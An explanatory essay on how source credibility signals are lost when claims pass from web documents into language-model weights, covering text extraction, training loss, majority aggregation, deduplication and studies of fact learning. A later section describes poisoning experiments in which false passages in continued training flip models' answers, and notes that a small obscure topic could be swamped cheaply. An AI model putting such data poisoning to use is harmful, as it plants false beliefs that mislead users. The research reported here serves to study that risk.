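# Loss of source credibility signals when knowledge passes through model weights

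## How a claim passes from a document into model weights

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts using an enormous collection of documents. After training, the model can state many facts from its weights alone. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. If someone asks when a certain bridge opened, the model may confidently give the correct year, but its answer won't indicate whether the year came from a public register, a local newspaper or a stranger's guess on a forum.

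People usually decide how far to trust a claim partly from credibility signals, which are cues such as its author, publisher, date and cited evidence. A page of search results shows some of these cues without any effort from the reader, but an answer from a model's weights usually shows none. Chatbots that search the web while they answer do show links, but only to the pages they found, and the weights still contribute to the answer without a link.

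Four questions about such an answer are easy to confuse:

- Where did the claim come from? This asks for its provenance, the record of its origin and of how people passed it on.
- What caused the answer? This asks which training examples moved the weights so that the model produced these words.
- What supports the claim? This asks for documents whose content states or implies it, whether or not they affected the model.
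- How far does the source deserve trust? This asks about a track record.

The first source of a claim, the reason a model repeats it, and the best evidence for it can all differ. For example, a surveyor may have been the first to record a bridge's date, but the model may repeat it because forty quiz sites copied it, and the best evidence may be in a council minute book that nobody has scanned. How often the surveyor got dates right is a separate question.

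### From web page to training text

Most training text starts as web pages that an automated crawler has downloaded. The article may be only a small part of a page's markup, so an extraction program keeps what looks like the main text and discards menus, adverts, images and most of the layout. Filters then drop pages that look like spam or are in an unwanted language, and a deduplication step removes repeated text. Finally, a tokenizer splits the remaining text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the pipeline packs the tokens into long sequences for training.

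Dataset builders often store a document's web address and crawl date in a separate field, but ordinary training uses only the text. Some developers deliberately add a description of the source to the text itself. Extracting text from a web page also removes some source information. An author's name survives only if the extractor treats the byline as part of the article rather than as page boilerplate. The extractor usually keeps a link's words but drops its URL. It keeps dates in the running prose but often drops those in the page header.

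Take an invented claim, that the Tarnbeck footbridge opened in 1887, and suppose it appears in two places.

| | Official register | Anonymous forum post |
|---|---|---|
| On the web page | Government address, crest, entry number, inspector's name, date of last review, link to the original survey | Forum address, username, avatar, date of the post, number of replies |
| In the training text | "Wrought iron, single span. The Tarnbeck footbridge opened in 1887." | "my nan used to go on about this lol. The Tarnbeck footbridge opened in 1887." |

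Nearly everything in the upper row is missing from the lower one. The sentence that states the claim is the same in both cases, but the text around it is still terse catalogue prose in one and chat in the other.

Vocabulary, tone and format survive cleaning, and a model can use them to distinguish a medical paper from the blog posts and forum threads around it. Talisman, an information architect, therefore goes too far in the essay *Where Provenance Ends, Knowledge Decays* by claiming that a model has no mechanism for doing so. The claim does hold for any provenance that existed only in the address, the crest and the links. If the forum user had pasted the register's sentence and added nothing, the two training texts would be identical. Deduplication might well then keep the forum's copy and delete the register's, since such programs generally compare texts and ignore the publisher's standing.

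### From training text to weights

Training consists of a guessing exercise repeated trillions of times. The model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then compares this forecast with the token that actually came next. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and weights $\theta$, it tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

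$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the text so far is "The Tarnbeck footbridge opened in" and the model gives the next token, "1887", a probability of one in a thousand (treating the year as a single token for simplicity). The loss on that token is about 6.9; at a probability of one in a hundred, it would be about 4.6. For each weight, the program calculates which direction of change would lower the loss and moves the weight slightly in that direction. The loss formula has no term for who wrote the text or whether it is true. If the forum user had typed 1987, the program would have adjusted the weights towards 1987 in the same way.

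The program does not do this one document at a time. It processes a batch of many sequences together and applies a single combined change:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

Here $B$ is the number of sequences in the batch, $\nabla L_i$ is the direction of weight change that would raise the loss on sequence $i$ fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The separate contributions can't be recovered from their sum, just as nobody can tell from the number 7 whether it came from 3 and 4 or from 5 and 2. This is the simplest form of the rule, and common training methods mix the contributions further by carrying part of each earlier change into later steps. Someone who had kept the data and the intermediate weights could recompute what the register's page contributed when it was processed, but the finished weights contain no separate record of that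 contribution.

If the model were trained on the two Tarnbeck texts at the same point in training, both would make it more likely to predict "1887". Their effects would be similar but not identical, because the preceding words affect the prediction. The pasted version would have exactly the same effect as the register.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed these small pushes directly. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose makers publish its training data and intermediate weights, and resumed training with extra passages added to some batches. The passages described things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars under a leader named Zorgon, so the information could not have been in the earlier training data. After each training step, the researchers measured the log probability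 of a key phrase in three kinds of test sentence: one copied from the passage, one that paraphrased it, and one that required combining several of its sentences.

The probability jumped as soon as the model had trained on a passage, then sank again while training continued on other text. When the passage came back every 100 steps, ten times in all, the gains accumulated. They were largest for the copied sentences and smallest for those that required combination. To track the forgetting, Chang and colleagues defined the share of the gain that remains after $t$ further steps:

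$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log probability of the key phrase, "before" is just before the first exposure, and "peak" is the high point after the last one. The share starts at 1 and reaches 0 when none of the gain is left. Its decline followed a power law. Repeating a passage word for word produced bigger jumps than showing new paraphrases of it, but also faster forgetting, and the two methods ended the run at a similar level. A model with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. Longer earlier training made no significant difference.

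All of those passages were false, yet the probabilities still rose. The experiment shows that repetition can store a false claim in the weights, at least when no other document contradicts it. Chang and colleagues did not vary the apparent source, so their results do not show whether the probabilities would have risen more if the same claims had been written in the style of an official register rather than a forum.

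### Provenance, credibility signals, reliability and truth

Among the definitions of provenance that Talisman collects, the shortest is the Society of American Archivists' "the origin or source of something". The definition from the US standards agency NIST includes the whole chronology of ownership and changes. This fuller definition is more useful for a claim because it covers who first made the claim, on what evidence, and who repeated it before it reached the reader.

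Source reliability is how often a source's claims of a given kind are true. The kind matters because a register may be accurate about opening dates but years out of date on load limits. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how language models choose between conflicting sources, follows older psychology in treating source credibility as an attitude towards the entity that a message comes from. Credibility is therefore the audience's view of a source, which may not match the source's track record. Credibility signals are the cues an audience relies on when it cannot check that record, and they can make a source seem more or less reliable than it is. A fraudster can copy a government crest, and a meticulous amateur may publish on a dated-looking web page.

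The footbridge example shows that a source's reliability, a claim's truth and its provenance can vary independently. Suppose the register gets 98 of every 100 opening dates right, but a clerk swaps two digits while copying the survey and enters 1878 for Tarnbeck. The claim is false, even though the register is as reliable as before and the page has the usual crest and entry number. A forum user who gets half of these dates wrong happens to remember this one correctly, so the claim is true despite its unreliable source. A local-history blogger also gives a date, along with her name, her address and the day she wrote it. The provenance of her claim is complete, but nobody has ever checked her dates, so her reliability is unknown.

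A reader with no other evidence should be 98 percent sure of a date from the register and 50 percent sure of one from the forum user. If the reader has only the sentence, and it is equally likely to come from either source, the reader should be 74 percent sure, which is too low for a date from the register and too high for one from the forum user.

### How people lose track of sources

Human memory has a version of the same problem. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for the processes by which people decide where a memory came from. Much later work follows the framework in *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), which holds that people usually infer the source from the qualities of the memory and from what else they know. For example, someone who recalls a conversation with a person they have never met can conclude that they imagined it. The paper also discusses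 errors in this inference, including cryptomnesia, in which people mistake another person's idea for their own, and the absorption of fiction into what people believe as fact. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the everyday example of trying to remember whether a story about an alien invasion was in a tabloid or a news magazine.

Losing the source can change what people believe. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles on then-disputed topics. Everyone read the same articles, except that each article had one of two conclusions and the source named at the end varied. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the students rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*,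 which 1 percent rated trustworthy. The students answered questionnaires five days before reading the articles, immediately afterward, and four weeks later. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings for the main analysis.

Immediately afterwards, the students had learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84.0 percent of quiz questions correctly for the trusted names and 81.5 percent for the distrusted ones. But the trusted sources were more persuasive. The net share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article's conclusion was 23.0 percent for trusted sources and 6.6 percent for distrusted ones. The pattern did not hold for every topic. On the future of cinemas, for example, the gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. Such exceptions were to be expected with only around 30 readings in each cell.

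Four weeks later the gap had closed. Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook summary of the same data, reports that the less credible sources were by then equally likely to have changed people's minds. Hovland and Weiss proposed that the content and the source had separated in the students' memory, so they no longer discounted what they had read in *Pravda*. Psychologists call this delayed rise in the influence of a distrusted message the sleeper effect.

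The rise proved hard to reproduce. Gillig and Greenwald reported repeated failures in 1974 and asked whether the effect should be abandoned. In 1988 Pratkanis and colleagues produced it fairly reliably, but only under narrow conditions, mainly that people learned of the discrediting source after reading the message. This is consistent with Hovland and Weiss's study, which printed the names at the end of the articles. The effect is probably real, but it probably doesn't happen to most dubious claims. The less famous quiz result is the 1951 finding most relevant to language models. The students learned facts from *Pravda* about as well as from Oppenheimer, and their distrust showed up in a separate judgement, which they could make only while they remembered the name.

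### Early warnings about answers without visible sources

Computer scientists raised this issue for language models before chatbots came into wide use. In their proposal *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and two colleagues at Google (2021) called the models of the time dilettantes. They wrote that such a model learns assertions from its training text but not which documents they belong to, so it cannot justify what it states by pointing to those documents. They traced this to a gap between sequences of words, on one side, and documents and their attributes, including provenance, authorship and authoritativeness, on the other. In one of their examples, a search engine answered a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine with a list of documents, while a language model returned a fluent paragraph that gave no sense of how authoritative it was.

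Metzler and colleagues proposed repairing the model by training it on the relations between words and document identifiers as well as on words, so that one system could both answer and cite. They wrote that if every document had an authoritativeness score, training, answering, or both should take it into account. They left open how to build such a system.

In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) argued that the aim itself was mistaken. Part of their argument assumed that language models cannot reason, which has become harder to defend. The rest was that when a system blends several sources into one reply, the user can no longer see the range of sources or compare them, and a citation at the end does not restore that range.

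Their best example is a person in the United States who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse. Many web pages state that "you" can call at any hour, but each hospital or insurer means its own patients. A list of search results shows an organisation's name beside each number, so the person has a chance to notice that the organisation matters. A single synthesised reply may give a working number for a line that will not serve them. The source is part of the claim's meaning here, because without it the reader cannot tell who "you" is, and no estimate of reliability would help. A current chatbot can ask which insurer the person has, which removes much of the difficulty here. However, it must first identify the need to ask, and the pages it was trained on seldom state that need explicitly.

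Shah and Bender recommended that search systems display sources prominently. Many products now attach links to their answers, and researchers have begun to measure how the links affect readers.

### What citations do to readers' trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) gave 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI search feature to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. Some participants saw the answers without references, and others saw the same text with clickable links. All participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for five items, including accuracy and trustworthiness. Links raised the average rating by 0.091 points, a small but statistically significant effect.

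In the group that saw links, Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link for three of the seven questions, chosen at random. More worryingly, participants rated these answers only 0.021 points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce. Participants with links spent about six seconds longer on each question, but the researchers found no sign that they noticed the bad ones. The result shows that readers do not audit references, but since only one link in an answer was bad, it does not show that they would accept an answer in which every reference was worthless.

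Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, came closer to testing that. Their 303 participants asked ChatGPT their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, every citation was a random link from another person's question. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, though according to Ding and colleagues still more than answers with none. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any.

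A larger experiment suggests that the overall effect is modest. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 people a single chatbot exchange with source icons, with some indication of confidence, or with neither. The indicators often did not change participants' ratings of trust and accuracy, and they made no difference to trust once participants learned whether the answer was right.

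A link under an answer also does not show which of the four questions the link answers. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), the same assistant may produce a claim, name an authority for it and describe the evidence, and a source marker is not the same as evidence that supports the claim. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, for example, ChatGPT wrote each answer first. The researchers' software then sent the finished answer to a search engine and attached the top results as citations. Even the links that the researchers classed as valid were pages that happened to match the answer, and ChatGPT had not consulted any of them when writing it.

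## Whether agreement among documents can replace knowledge of the source

A missing source would matter less if the model's answer were nearly always right anyway, and there is a serious argument that it should be. For any well-known subject, the training text contains more documents than a person could read in a lifetime. If most of them agree, a reader arguably gains little from knowing who wrote each one. The argument rests on four premises:

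- On most questions, more documents give the right answer than give any particular wrong one.
- Errors scatter. Writers who get a fact wrong do so independently and in different ways.
- Training takes in all of these documents, so the model's probabilities roughly match how often each answer appears.
- The model then outputs the answer that it considers most probable.

Together these would make the model's answer roughly the majority view of the documents behind it, more reliable than most of them and possibly than any of them.

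### How poor sources can add up to a good answer

The mathematics goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each juror has the same probability, above one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the jurors' errors are independent. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the jury and approaches certainty. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time in a jury of 11 and about 98 percent of the time in a jury of 101.

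Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version for models that imitate people. Suppose $k$ experts answer equally many questions, and expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A model that fits their answers perfectly reproduces the average:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's score. This changes with temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours probable outputs over improbable ones. At a temperature near zero, the model always outputs the most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

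Imagine that 100 people write down the year in which the Tarnbeck footbridge opened. Twenty correctly write 1887, and the other 80 give 40 different wrong years, with two people choosing each. A model that matches these frequencies gives 1887 a probability of 20 percent and each wrong year 2 percent. Picking years in proportion to these probabilities gives the right answer one time in five. Always picking the most probable year gives the right answer every time, even though 80 of the 100 people were wrong.

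Now suppose that the 80 all copied 1878 from one misprinted guidebook. The program that always picks the most probable year will output 1878 every time. Voting cancels scattered errors, but it also makes the program repeat a widely shared error in every answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the favourable case on chess. They trained small models on games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated below a set ceiling, and then had the models play a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. A model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass its players, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its training games.

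Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, moved the test to factual claims. They created a network of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each believed a mix of true and corrupted facts. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on simple paragraphs expressing the experts' beliefs. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 percent of the facts, and whose errors were independent, the model completed over 80 percent of the facts correctly. When it picked answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The aggregation argument is therefore sound when its premises hold, even if each source is wrong most of the time.

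### Questions on which the common answer is wrong

The most common answer can be wrong even if nobody copied anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because the voters did not influence one another. Voters often share evidence, concepts and methods. If ten visitors to a footbridge each read its date on the same misleading plaque, they will all make the same mistake without having met.

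The entry describes a version of Condorcet's theorem that allows for this. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. For example, if the evidence in circulation favours the right answer on 90 percent of questions and the wrong answer on the rest, a majority of a million independent readers of that evidence will be right about 90 percent of the time. Adding documents based on the same evidence won't raise that limit.

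Abreu and colleagues accept that people often share misconceptions, and they identify a condition that can rescue the argument. Experts must write more about what they know than about what they don't. In the case of two experts, $a$ and $b$, they prove that the model can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r$ is how well an expert does on question $x$ and $g$ is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote. In words, whoever writes more on a question must tend to be the one who is better at it. In simulations in which each expert knew just 1 or 10 percent of the facts, models became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they mostly wrote within their own fields.

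A model can benefit from agreement among documents without source labels if the amount of text supporting a claim reflects expertise. That is plausible for cryptography, since people who know nothing about it seldom write about it at length, but less plausible for health, diet or celebrity gossip. For the footbridge, the register contains one entry, while forty quiz sites repeat whatever date they found.

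Even if a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, a reader cannot tell from that figure which answers are wrong. Knowing whether an answer is based on a plaque or on the original survey would help the reader sort the right answers from the wrong ones.

### How often a fact must appear

Early research showed that the third premise, that training takes in everything, holds much better for common facts than for rare ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. They treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both the main subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25 percent of questions with around 10 relevant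 documents and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000.

People who could see the background text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had originally had many relevant ones. This is good evidence that the documents, as a group, caused the correct answers. It doesn't show which documents did so, or whether many of them were copies of a single document.

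The counts were also rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 "relevant" documents, only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained some of it. The accuracy figures come from 2022 models and are long out of date, but researchers have continued to study how accuracy depends on frequency.

Chang and colleagues, whose Martian government example appeared in the previous section, explained this by the forgetting they had measured. If a fact reappears only after the model has lost what it gained from the last appearance, the model has to learn it again almost from scratch, however long training lasts. They call the longest interval between appearances that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They inferred this threshold from forgetting curves rather than observing it directly, and they expect it to vary between kinds of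 fact.

More recent experiments control the number of exposures exactly by inserting invented facts into the training data. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used this method on models with 360 million weights and found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 exposures to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The paper suggests that Kandpal and colleagues found slower learning partly because they counted documents that mentioned the right names without stating the fact. A logarithmic curve also makes obscure subjects the easiest to distort, because a few dozen extra copies have far more effect on a fact with ten mentions than on one with ten thousand.

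*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about the role of repetition, and argues that the form in which a fact appears matters as well as how often it appears. The content of a model's earlier training also affects what it can learn later. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers trained existing models further on documents with updated facts. The strongest predictor of whether a model learned a new fact was how often its original training text had mentioned the person or place involved. Models often learned updates about familiar subjects and then lost them, and never learned some updates about obscure ones. In one long training run, the loss kept falling and then levelled off, but factual recall peaked after three to five passes through the documents and then collapsed.

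A model doesn't give every document equal weight. It may learn nothing from a carefully written document on an obscure subject if that document appears only once in the training data, and it may learn to weight some kinds of source more heavily than others. It reliably learns what many documents repeat, so it is important to know why they repeat it.

### Ten reports, or one report ten times

Suppose that a reader thinks a claim is unlikely, with odds of 1 to 10 in its favour. Reports then arrive, and each is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a factor for each report:

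$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{reports})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{reports})} = \frac{1}{10} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(\text{report}_i \mid \text{true, earlier reports})}{P(\text{report}_i \mid \text{false, earlier reports})}$$

If ten people investigated separately, every factor is 2. The odds become $2^{10}/10$, or about 102 to 1, and the reader should be about 99 percent sure. If one person investigated and nine others copied the result without checking it, only the investigator's factor is 2. The copiers would have repeated the report whether it was true or false, so each of their factors is 1. The odds become 2 to 10, and the reader should be about 17 percent sure.

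| Separate investigations behind the ten reports | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 to 10 | 99% |
| 4 | 16 to 10 | 62% |
| 2 | 4 to 10 | 29% |
| 1 | 2 to 10 | 17% |

In each of the four rows, all ten documents agree. The claim can still be almost certain or probably false, depending on the history of the reports, which is part of their provenance.

A copied report can still add evidence. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle of discounting opinions that are not independent does not always hold. The formula shows one way it can fail. Suppose nine editors each decide separately whether to reprint the first report, and each reprints 80 percent of true reports but only 60 percent of false ones. Every reprint then multiplies the odds by 4/3, and the ten reports together make the claim about 73 percent likely. An editor who reprints true and false reports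 equally often adds no evidence, however selective the editor is in other respects. The reader therefore needs to know whether anyone along the way checked the claim, as well as whether the documents share an ancestor.

A model trained on text alone may be unable to tell ten independent investigators from ten copiers. If both groups wrote the same ten sentences, the training data would be identical and so would the weights, and even a very intelligent model could not recover the difference. Usually, though, the texts contain clues that a capable model could learn to recognise. Copies may share a misprint or an odd phrase, or credit the same newspaper, while people who investigated separately tend to mention different details.

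But the training objective rewards the model for predicting text, and a widely copied claim is easy to predict. If the eleventh page about the footbridge will probably repeat the date on the first ten, predicting that date lowers the model's loss, whether or not the ten pages are independent. Recognising a copy helps the model predict the next copy, but does not by itself lower the model's confidence in the claim. A model that receives ten copied pages from a search tool can at least compare them side by side.

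*You Don't Need a Ministry of Truth to Build a Memory Hole*, a personal essay, uses an invented example to show how counting documents can mislead. Of 458 documents about a disputed event, 417 support one interpretation and 41 the other. But 290 of the 417 go back to a single wire-service report, 92 go back to a single organisation's statement, and the remaining 35 cite one another. The 41 include several independent primary sources. The essay also imagines a tyre company that owns five review sites, all favourable to its tyre. The sites are accurate and well written, but their agreement is worthless as evidence because they share an owner.

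Adding more data doesn't necessarily add independent sources either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections assembled by different groups. For each collection, they ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents it contained. The rankings were nearly the same, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. This comparison measures the amount of coverage, not its accuracy, but it suggests that separately built collections cover the same subjects in much the same proportions.

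### What deduplication can fix

Developers already remove many copies before training, mostly to save computation and to stop models from reciting text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on such collections and run without a prompt copied over 1 percent of their output word for word from the training data. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often.

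Deduplication solves part of the independence problem. If nine of ten reports are exact copies, a program can reduce them to one, and the claim then appears in the training data about as often as it should. But the program compares wording and doesn't check where the documents came from. It keeps nine reworded versions of a press release, and may merge two registers that independently recorded the same thing in the same standard format. Rewording used to take effort, but a language model can now write fifty versions of a claim in seconds.

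In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, models forgot paraphrases more slowly than exact repetitions. A deduplication program removes the copies that are easy to detect and leaves the reworded ones, which models retain longer. Even when the program correctly removes a copy, the model usually gets no information about how many copies there were or where they came from.

### Errors that follow a rule

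Errors may also be hard to learn because they are scattered, while correct answers share a pattern that the model can pick up. If so, training would favour the truth even when true and false answers are equally common. Krestnikov (2026) tested this on mathematics in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The title refers to the idea that a model compresses its training text, and that a true system of answers may take less space to store than a collection of unrelated mistakes.

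Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and calculus. Each appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the text, every incorrect solution contained a random error. In another, the incorrect solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule. Krestnikov then trained models from scratch and measured how they divided their probability:

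$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The sum covers every incorrect solution the error generator could have produced for that problem. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent.

Earlier work usually compared the correct answer with a single incorrect one, which can overstate how much a model favours the correct answer. Suppose that a model divides its probability equally between right and wrong, but hasn't retained which of ten possible errors was in its training data. The correct answer gets 50 percent and each error gets 5 percent, so the correct answer wins every comparison although the model gives the errors the same total probability. In Krestnikov's largest model of the first series, with 86 million weights, the correct solution beat the incorrect one in 87.4 percent of such pairs,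 but its share against all possible errors was only 59.0 percent.

The table below gives the share for each model size. The first four models were tested on problems from their training text, and the larger ones, which used a different design, were tested on new problems. In the last column, the false answer varied between problems, but the model could learn to predict it.

| Weights in the model | Random errors | One false rule | Predictable choice of error |
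|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | |
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 43.4% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5% | 50.7% | 43.1% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

When the errors were random, models with 86 million weights or more favored the correct answer by a modest margin. Small models spread probability over solutions that never appeared, so the low scores of the smallest models don't mean that they favored errors. A model with 3.5 million weights put only 64.1 percent of its probability on the correct answer even after training on a related set of problems with no errors.

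Models of every size showed no preference for the truth over a single false rule. The scores slightly below 50 percent in the first series are mostly due to the false solutions being shorter, which made them more probable. One exception was a separate experiment in which a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication of each solution. The 86-million-weight model scored 55.6 percent in favor of the correct answer, a result for which Krestnikov has no explanation.

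The last column of the table comes from a control experiment. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers. In the random version, the generator picked one at random. In the predictable version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the choice, so a model could learn to predict the error. The correct share was about 55 percent in the random version and about 44 percent in the predictable one. When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 48 or 49 percent.

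The result doesn't establish that the models had come to prefer the false system. At 474 million weights, the correct answer still received 65.1 percent of the combined probability of that answer and the particular error in the training text. The models may also have learned the arithmetic less well, and Krestnikov had not kept the measurements needed to separate the two explanations. The revised paper withdraws an earlier claim that models reject more complex false systems more strongly, because the apparent effect came from comparing the correct answer with one error at a time.

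Frequency still mattered a great deal. When 60 percent of the solutions followed a false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs, and at 80 percent it did so in 90 percent of pairs. The correct solution did better against random errors. When there were four random errors for each correct solution, an 86-million-weight model gave the correct one a share of 36.1 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected from its frequency.

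These results support the premise about scattering in an unexpected way. The model favors correct answers over scattered errors even when the two are equally frequent, but mostly doesn't favor them over consistent errors. This is hard to apply to testimony. A model can work out a multiplication from the problem itself, and it can learn how from thousands of correct solutions to other problems, but nobody can work out the opening date of the Tarnbeck footbridge from the dates of other bridges. If one document gives 1887 and another 1878, there may be no general rule that either date follows or breaks.

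Facts constrain one another to some extent. A bridge can't have opened before its engineer was born, and a model may learn enough surrounding history to assign one date a higher probability than another. But false accounts can also fit together. Krestnikov tested this by consistently replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of original and altered paragraphs showed no preference for the originals.

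The text in the experiments also carried no information about its sources. No author had a track record, and nothing suggested that one solution came from a textbook and another from a careless student. The experiments therefore can't show what a model would do if such signals were present.

### Repeated falsehoods in continued training

Developers often update a finished model by training it further on new text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) asked how much false text it takes at this stage to overturn a fact the model has already learned. They paired uncontroversial facts with plausible errors, such as the claim that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck, or that the striped relative of the horse is an okapi instead of a zebra. GPT-5 generated the errors, and a researcher checked them.

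The team then produced many passages stating each claim in the style of social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news stories, forum posts and academic papers. They removed near-duplicates with a standard program, so the wording of the false claims varied. They continued training four versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, on text about 52 subjects, with 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent of the passages false.

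To measure a change of belief, Churina and colleagues compared the log probabilities of the two answers:

$$\Delta LL = \log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{incorrect answer})$$

A positive value means that the model favours the truth, and a negative value means that it has switched to the false answer. They also counted how often the models gave the false answer. At a dose of 10 percent, the models gave it 21 to 28 percent of the time. At 50 percent, most of the models gave it more than 60 percent of the time, and at 90 and 100 percent they gave it 79 to 91 percent of the time. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The version with 3 billion weights was the most resistant, while the largest was the most affected at the highest doses.

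The models did not become generally confused. In the 3-billion-weight version, the share of ambiguous answers fell from 35 percent at the lowest dose to 15 percent at the highest, so a reader would get no warning from the tone of the answer.

The result at the lowest dose is the hardest to reconcile with the aggregation argument. If the clean passages stated the true versions of the same facts, as the paired design suggests, true statements outnumbered false ones nine to one, and a majority vote should have preserved every fact. But the experiment had no zero-dose condition, so some of these false answers may be mistakes the models would have made anyway.

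The model's answer also depended on how the researchers asked the question. In the paper's detailed example, about the hockey puck, a dose of 10 percent was enough to change the answer when the model had to complete a sentence or reply in a fixed data format. When asked directly, the model still answered correctly until all of the text was false. So at low doses the model had learned to produce the false claim in some settings, but not to treat it as true across related questions.

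The project's conference abstract, also titled *Layer of Truth*, describes beliefs as flipping after "minimal poisoned exposure". That wording is too strong for these figures, because one passage in ten is a large share of a corpus devoted to a few dozen facts. Nobody could easily put the claim that the puck is a ball on a tenth of all web pages about hockey. But for an obscure subject with only ten pages, one person could reach that share in an afternoon.

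Churina and colleagues report that common, concrete facts, such as which animal runs fastest, changed more readily than specialised ones. Their examples make this hard to judge, since one of the "specialised" facts is that a doctor who cuts into the body is a surgeon. If the pattern is real, it contrasts with what happens when a false claim appears in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models and found that they tend to keep their memorised answer when a prompt contradicts it if the subject is common in the training data, although model families varied widely. A familiar fact may therefore be much less likely to change when a user supplies one contradicting document than when many such documents appear in the next round of training.

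## Whether models learn more from sources that proved reliable

A model that judged claims by the number of documents repeating them would treat forty copies of one guess as forty pieces of evidence. It would do better if it learned more from sources that other documents had confirmed. The loss formula has no term for the source, but ordinary training may still teach the model to do this. If a bridge register's dates usually match those in newspapers and local histories, a model that treats the register's dates as true will predict the newspapers and histories better. It gets no such benefit from treating the dates on an error-prone forum as true.

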